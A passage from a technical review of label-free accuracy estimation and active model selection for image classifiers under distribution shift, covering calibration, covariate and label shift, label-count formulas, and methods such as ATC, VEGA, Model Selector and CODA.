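SoftmaxCorr gives the same score to a perfect model and one that confidently swaps two equally common classes. Mean confidence and ATC can't distinguish these models either, because both measures depend only on the model's confidence. VEGA also fails here because it groups the images by the model's own predictions, and with two classes there is only one distance to compare.

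Unequal class sizes make confident errors a little easier to detect. If 90% of the images showed cats and 10% showed dogs, a model that swapped the two labels would predict "dog" far too often, and its SoftmaxCorr would fall to 0.22. A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but a model may well confuse two similar species very confidently.

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in 2022. Even if you know everything about some labelled source data and which images occur in the target data, you can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if these facts, plus your assumptions about the shift, leave one possible labelling of the target images. If more than one labelling is possible, a classifier's accuracy can depend on which is true, and the unlabelled images fit them all equally well.

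Either of two common assumptions removes the ambiguity. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the probability of each class for a given image stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Someone who knows which one holds can estimate accuracy by reweighting the labelled data.

The choice between them can change which model is best. In an invented example, half the slides in a labelled collection show tumours, and 90% of the tumour slides and 30% of the healthy ones are dark. Model A answers "tumour" for dark slides and "healthy" for light ones, while model B always answers "tumour". At a new hospital, 84% of the slides are dark.

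| Assumption | Slides with tumours | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Covariate shift | 65% | 77% | 65% |

Under label shift, 90% of all slides must show tumours for 84% to be dark. Under covariate shift, 75% of the dark slides and 12.5% of the light ones still show tumours, or 65% overall. Model B is slightly better under label shift and much worse under covariate shift, even though the unlabelled slides are the same in both cases.

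Neither covariate shift nor label shift fits very well when CLIP is tested on sketches and the labelled data are ImageNet photographs. Covariate shift requires every kind of target image to occur in the labelled data, and label shift requires a drawn dog to look like a photographed one. In practice, label-free methods rely on the looser assumption that confidence and correctness are related on the target images much as they are elsewhere.

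Garg and colleagues analyze ATC in a simplified case with two features, where one always indicates the right class and the other is misleading in some images. They prove that ATC's threshold stays correct however much the shift changes how often the second feature is misleading. But if the reliable feature is also weaker in the target images, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Measured failures

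ATC estimates accuracy less well when familiar classes contain unfamiliar kinds of object. Garg and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. After temperature adjustment, the best version of ATC gave estimates that were off by 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets, compared with 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet. Every other method they tested did worse.

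Label-free rankings fail most clearly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides on which equally good models can perform very differently at a new hospital. Tu and colleagues ranked 45 models trained for this task and compared the rankings with the models' F1 scores on the new hospital's slides, with both classes weighted equally.

| Ranking method | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.420 |
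| Mean top confidence | 0.192 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.192 |
| Accuracy on the original hospitals | −0.021 |
| ATC | −0.111 |

Accuracy on the original hospitals, which plays the role of ImageNet accuracy here, does not help rank the models. ATC has the same problem because it starts from that accuracy. The two confidence scores tie because, with only two classes, the gap between the class probabilities is always twice the top probability minus one. SoftmaxCorr does best, with a rho of 0.42, but if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that puts only about 64% of model pairs in the right order, against 50% by chance. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on misleading features that happened to work at the original hospitals.

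SoftmaxCorr also ranks models less accurately on small samples outside the ImageNet family. On CINIC, a set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, its rho was 0.821 with all the images and 0.596 with a random 1% of them. On ImageNet-V2, however, its rho was 0.851 with samples of 100 images, higher than with samples of 500 or 1,000, so results from small samples depend partly on chance.

VEGA's rankings can be good overall but unreliable at the top. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, Ding and colleagues report a tau of 0.78 over all 31 CLIP models. But VEGA found only two of the true best five and put them in the wrong order, so the tau for those two was −1. That figure overstates the failure, because VEGA's first choice still matched the best accuracy, 76%. On handwritten digits, VEGA put the two top models it found in the right order, but its first choice was 18 points less accurate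 than the best model.

The overall tau can't show how well a method ranks the best models, because it hardly depends on their order. The 31 models form 465 pairs, and only ten of these are among the best five models. Reversing all ten would lower tau by only 0.04. Averaged over the ten tasks, VEGA's tau was 0.62 for the whole ranking and 0.20 among the top models it found. For choosing a single model, the accuracy lost by not picking the best one is a better measure than either tau.

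### Confidence in different kinds of model

Scores based on confidence assume that 80% confidence corresponds to about the same accuracy in every candidate model. Researchers check this with the expected calibration error. They group the test images by the model's confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. The error is zero if the model is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

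For zero-shot CLIP the error is moderate but varies by dataset. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports errors for a ViT-B/16 of 3.1 points on ImageNet-V2, 3.5 on ImageNet-R, 4.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.3 on ImageNet-A. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports errors from 1.6 points on everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite photographs. These errors are larger than the gap between most good candidates, so they can spoil a ranking unless all the candidates share them.

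Adjusting a model to the unlabelled test images makes the problem worse. One such method, TPS, raised CLIP's average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants from 57.2% to 63.2%, but also raised its calibration error from 5.0 to 28.5 points. Ranking adapted and unadapted models together by confidence would therefore be unwise.

The training method matters too. In *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of classifying everyday postures, SigLIP gave flatter probabilities than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP models, with smaller gaps between the top two classes. The study attributes this to SigLIP's pair-by-pair loss. A single shared temperature suited the CLIP-type models but not SigLIP. VEGA uses one temperature for every model, so it may underrate SigLIP. Tu and colleagues found that even CLIP models of similar accuracy can differ from one another when trained on different subsets of LAION.

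Supervised classifiers also differ from one another in calibration. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that older networks tend to be overconfident on ImageNet and newer ones underconfident. The newer ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an error of 3.8 points. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 77%. The transformer's average must be at least 78%, whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Ranking the two by mean confidence would then put the less accurate model first.

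The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by the number that makes the true classes of some labelled images most probable. It cut ConvNeXt's error to 1.6 points. Under strong shifts, however, it can increase the error. Hekler and colleagues found that on the most heavily distorted ImageNet photographs, it left the error of EVA, another newer network, 3.4 points higher than no correction did. Distortion had already raised EVA's confidence relative to its accuracy, and the correction for underconfidence raised it further.

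Scaling works better for vision-language models. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 of them, including CLIP, BLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA models, with ImageNet-trained classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images, sketches and renditions. After scaling on ImageNet images, the average calibration error was 5 points for the vision-language models and 15 for the ImageNet-trained classifiers. Scaling alone therefore doesn't make the two groups comparable, and confidence will probably still overstate the ImageNet-trained classifiers' accuracy on drawings.

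Among vision-language models alone, about 40 to 50 random labelled images were enough for the scaling, and they could come from classes other than the target's. Tu and colleagues scaled the models on CIFAR-10 images or DomainNet photographs, and found that mean confidence on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch then had a correlation above 0.90 with accuracy. A user could do the same with public images and no target labels. But ImageNet accuracy already ranks vision-language models about as well on those two sets, so it isn't clear that scaled confidence would lead to a better choice of model.

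### How many labels separate two models?

Labels avoid the calibration problem, because they show directly which model is right. The number needed depends on the gap between the models and on how often exactly one of them is right. If both models are right on an image, or both wrong, its label says nothing about which is better. Let q be the share of images on which exactly one is right and g the gap in accuracy. A 95% confidence interval for the gap should exclude zero once the number of random labelled images n satisfies

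n > 1.96² · (q − g²) / g²

Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the images (q = 20%). If their accuracies differ by two points, the better model alone is right on 11% of the images and the other alone on 9%. The formula then gives 3.84 × 0.1996/0.0004, or about 1,900 images.

| Gap in accuracy | Labels for an interval that excludes zero | Chance that 100 labels favour the better model |
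|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 1,900 | 67% |
| 5 points | about 300 | 87% |
| 10 points | about 70 | 99% |

These label counts are minimums. The measured gap falls below the true one about half the time, so getting a clear result four times out of five takes roughly twice as many labels, or about 3,900 for a two-point gap and 150 for a ten-point gap. Both models should also classify the same images. If two models with around 80% accuracy were tested on separate images, a two-point gap would need at least about 3,100 labels per model.

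A user who only wants a good model doesn't need that much proof. With 100 labels, the chance of choosing the worse of two models whose accuracy differs by two points is about one in three, so the average loss is about 0.7 points. For a ten-point gap, the average loss is about 0.1 points. A user can therefore reliably rule out much worse models with 100 labels, but can't reliably order models of similar accuracy, where the order matters least.

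Random sampling also wastes most of its labels. When two models give an image the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so its label doesn't help rank them. The predictions alone identify these images, so they can be skipped before labelling. If the models in the example disagree on 25% of the images, labelling only images from that quarter gives the same precision with about 480 labels instead of 1,900.

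### Labelling the images on which models disagree

Active model selection extends this idea to many candidate models. A program runs every model on the unlabelled images and selects the image whose label should help most to identify the best model. A person labels that image, the program updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple version called Model Selector in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. Every candidate starts with the same probability of being the best. After each label, Model Selector multiplies the probability of each model that predicted that label by (1 − ε)/ε, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ε = 0.4 the factor is 1.5, so if model A gets one label right and model B gets it wrong, the odds between them go from 50:50 to 60:40, and a second such label makes them 69:31. With ε = 0.1 the factor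 is 9, and one such label makes the odds 90:10. The researchers warn that such large steps overfit the first few labels. They set ε without any labels by running the procedure with the models' most common prediction for each example in place of its true label.

In tests on 18 collections with over 1,500 models, Model Selector found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative, though the reduction is typically smaller. To get reliably within one point of the best model on ImageNet, it needed 54% fewer labels. On three versions of ImageNet-V2, it needed 58% fewer, 48% fewer and 6% more. It needed 24% more on Drift, a dataset very unlike the models' training data.

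Later papers adapt the approach to chatbots. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports needing up to 85% fewer labels to find a near-best language model, and *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) handles queries that arrive one at a time.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method that estimates each model's chance of being the best before any images are labelled, instead of starting from equal odds. For each image, CODA adds up all the models' probabilities and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label. It uses these labels to estimate a table for each model, giving the probability of each answer for each true class. From the tables it calculates the probability that each model is the best, then selects the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model that is. Labelling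 one sketch of an axe also improves the estimates for every other image that probably shows an axe.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models. With fewer than 25 labels, it chose a model within one point of the best more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels, it did so more than 80% of the time. It had the lowest total loss over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks. The table shows how many points of accuracy the chosen model lost compared with the best one. The DomainNet row averages 12 tasks with photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, and the last two rows are text tasks.

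| Task | Accuracy on original data, no target labels | CODA, no labels | 50 random labels | CODA, 50 labels | CODA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 4.3 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 9.8 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| CivilComments | – | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
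| CoLA | – | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 56.0 |

On DomainNet, CODA's advantage over random labelling at 50 labels comes entirely from its starting point. It lost 1.1 points both with no labels and with 50, while random labelling lost 2.0. The models' consensus was a good guide there. Choosing the most confident model on those tasks, also without labels, lost 4.4 points on average. On the tumour slides the consensus was badly wrong, and EnsV, another label-free method that relies on the models' combined prediction, lost 13.1 points. Fifty random labels corrected the error as well as 50 chosen ones.

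On CoLA, CODA's choice was within 0.4 points of the best model after 50 labels but 56 points behind after 100. Kay and colleagues found that CODA had assumed the two classes were more balanced than they were and had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. Unbalanced classes also misled CODA on CivilComments, where labeling randomly chosen examples worked better. Checking the final choice on a few dozen randomly chosen labeled examples, kept aside for this purpose, would easily catch a 56-point mistake.

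Both studies mainly test supervised classifiers, so it is unknown how many labels their methods would save for a pool of CLIP and BLIP models. Model Selector should suit such a pool because it needs only each model's predicted class. Temperatures therefore don't matter, BLIP's matching and contrastive scores can be separate candidates, and so can each combination of model and prompt template. CODA is riskier because it starts from the models' consensus, and CLIP models with similar training data may share mistakes. CODA will count a shared mistake as correct until enough labels contradict it.
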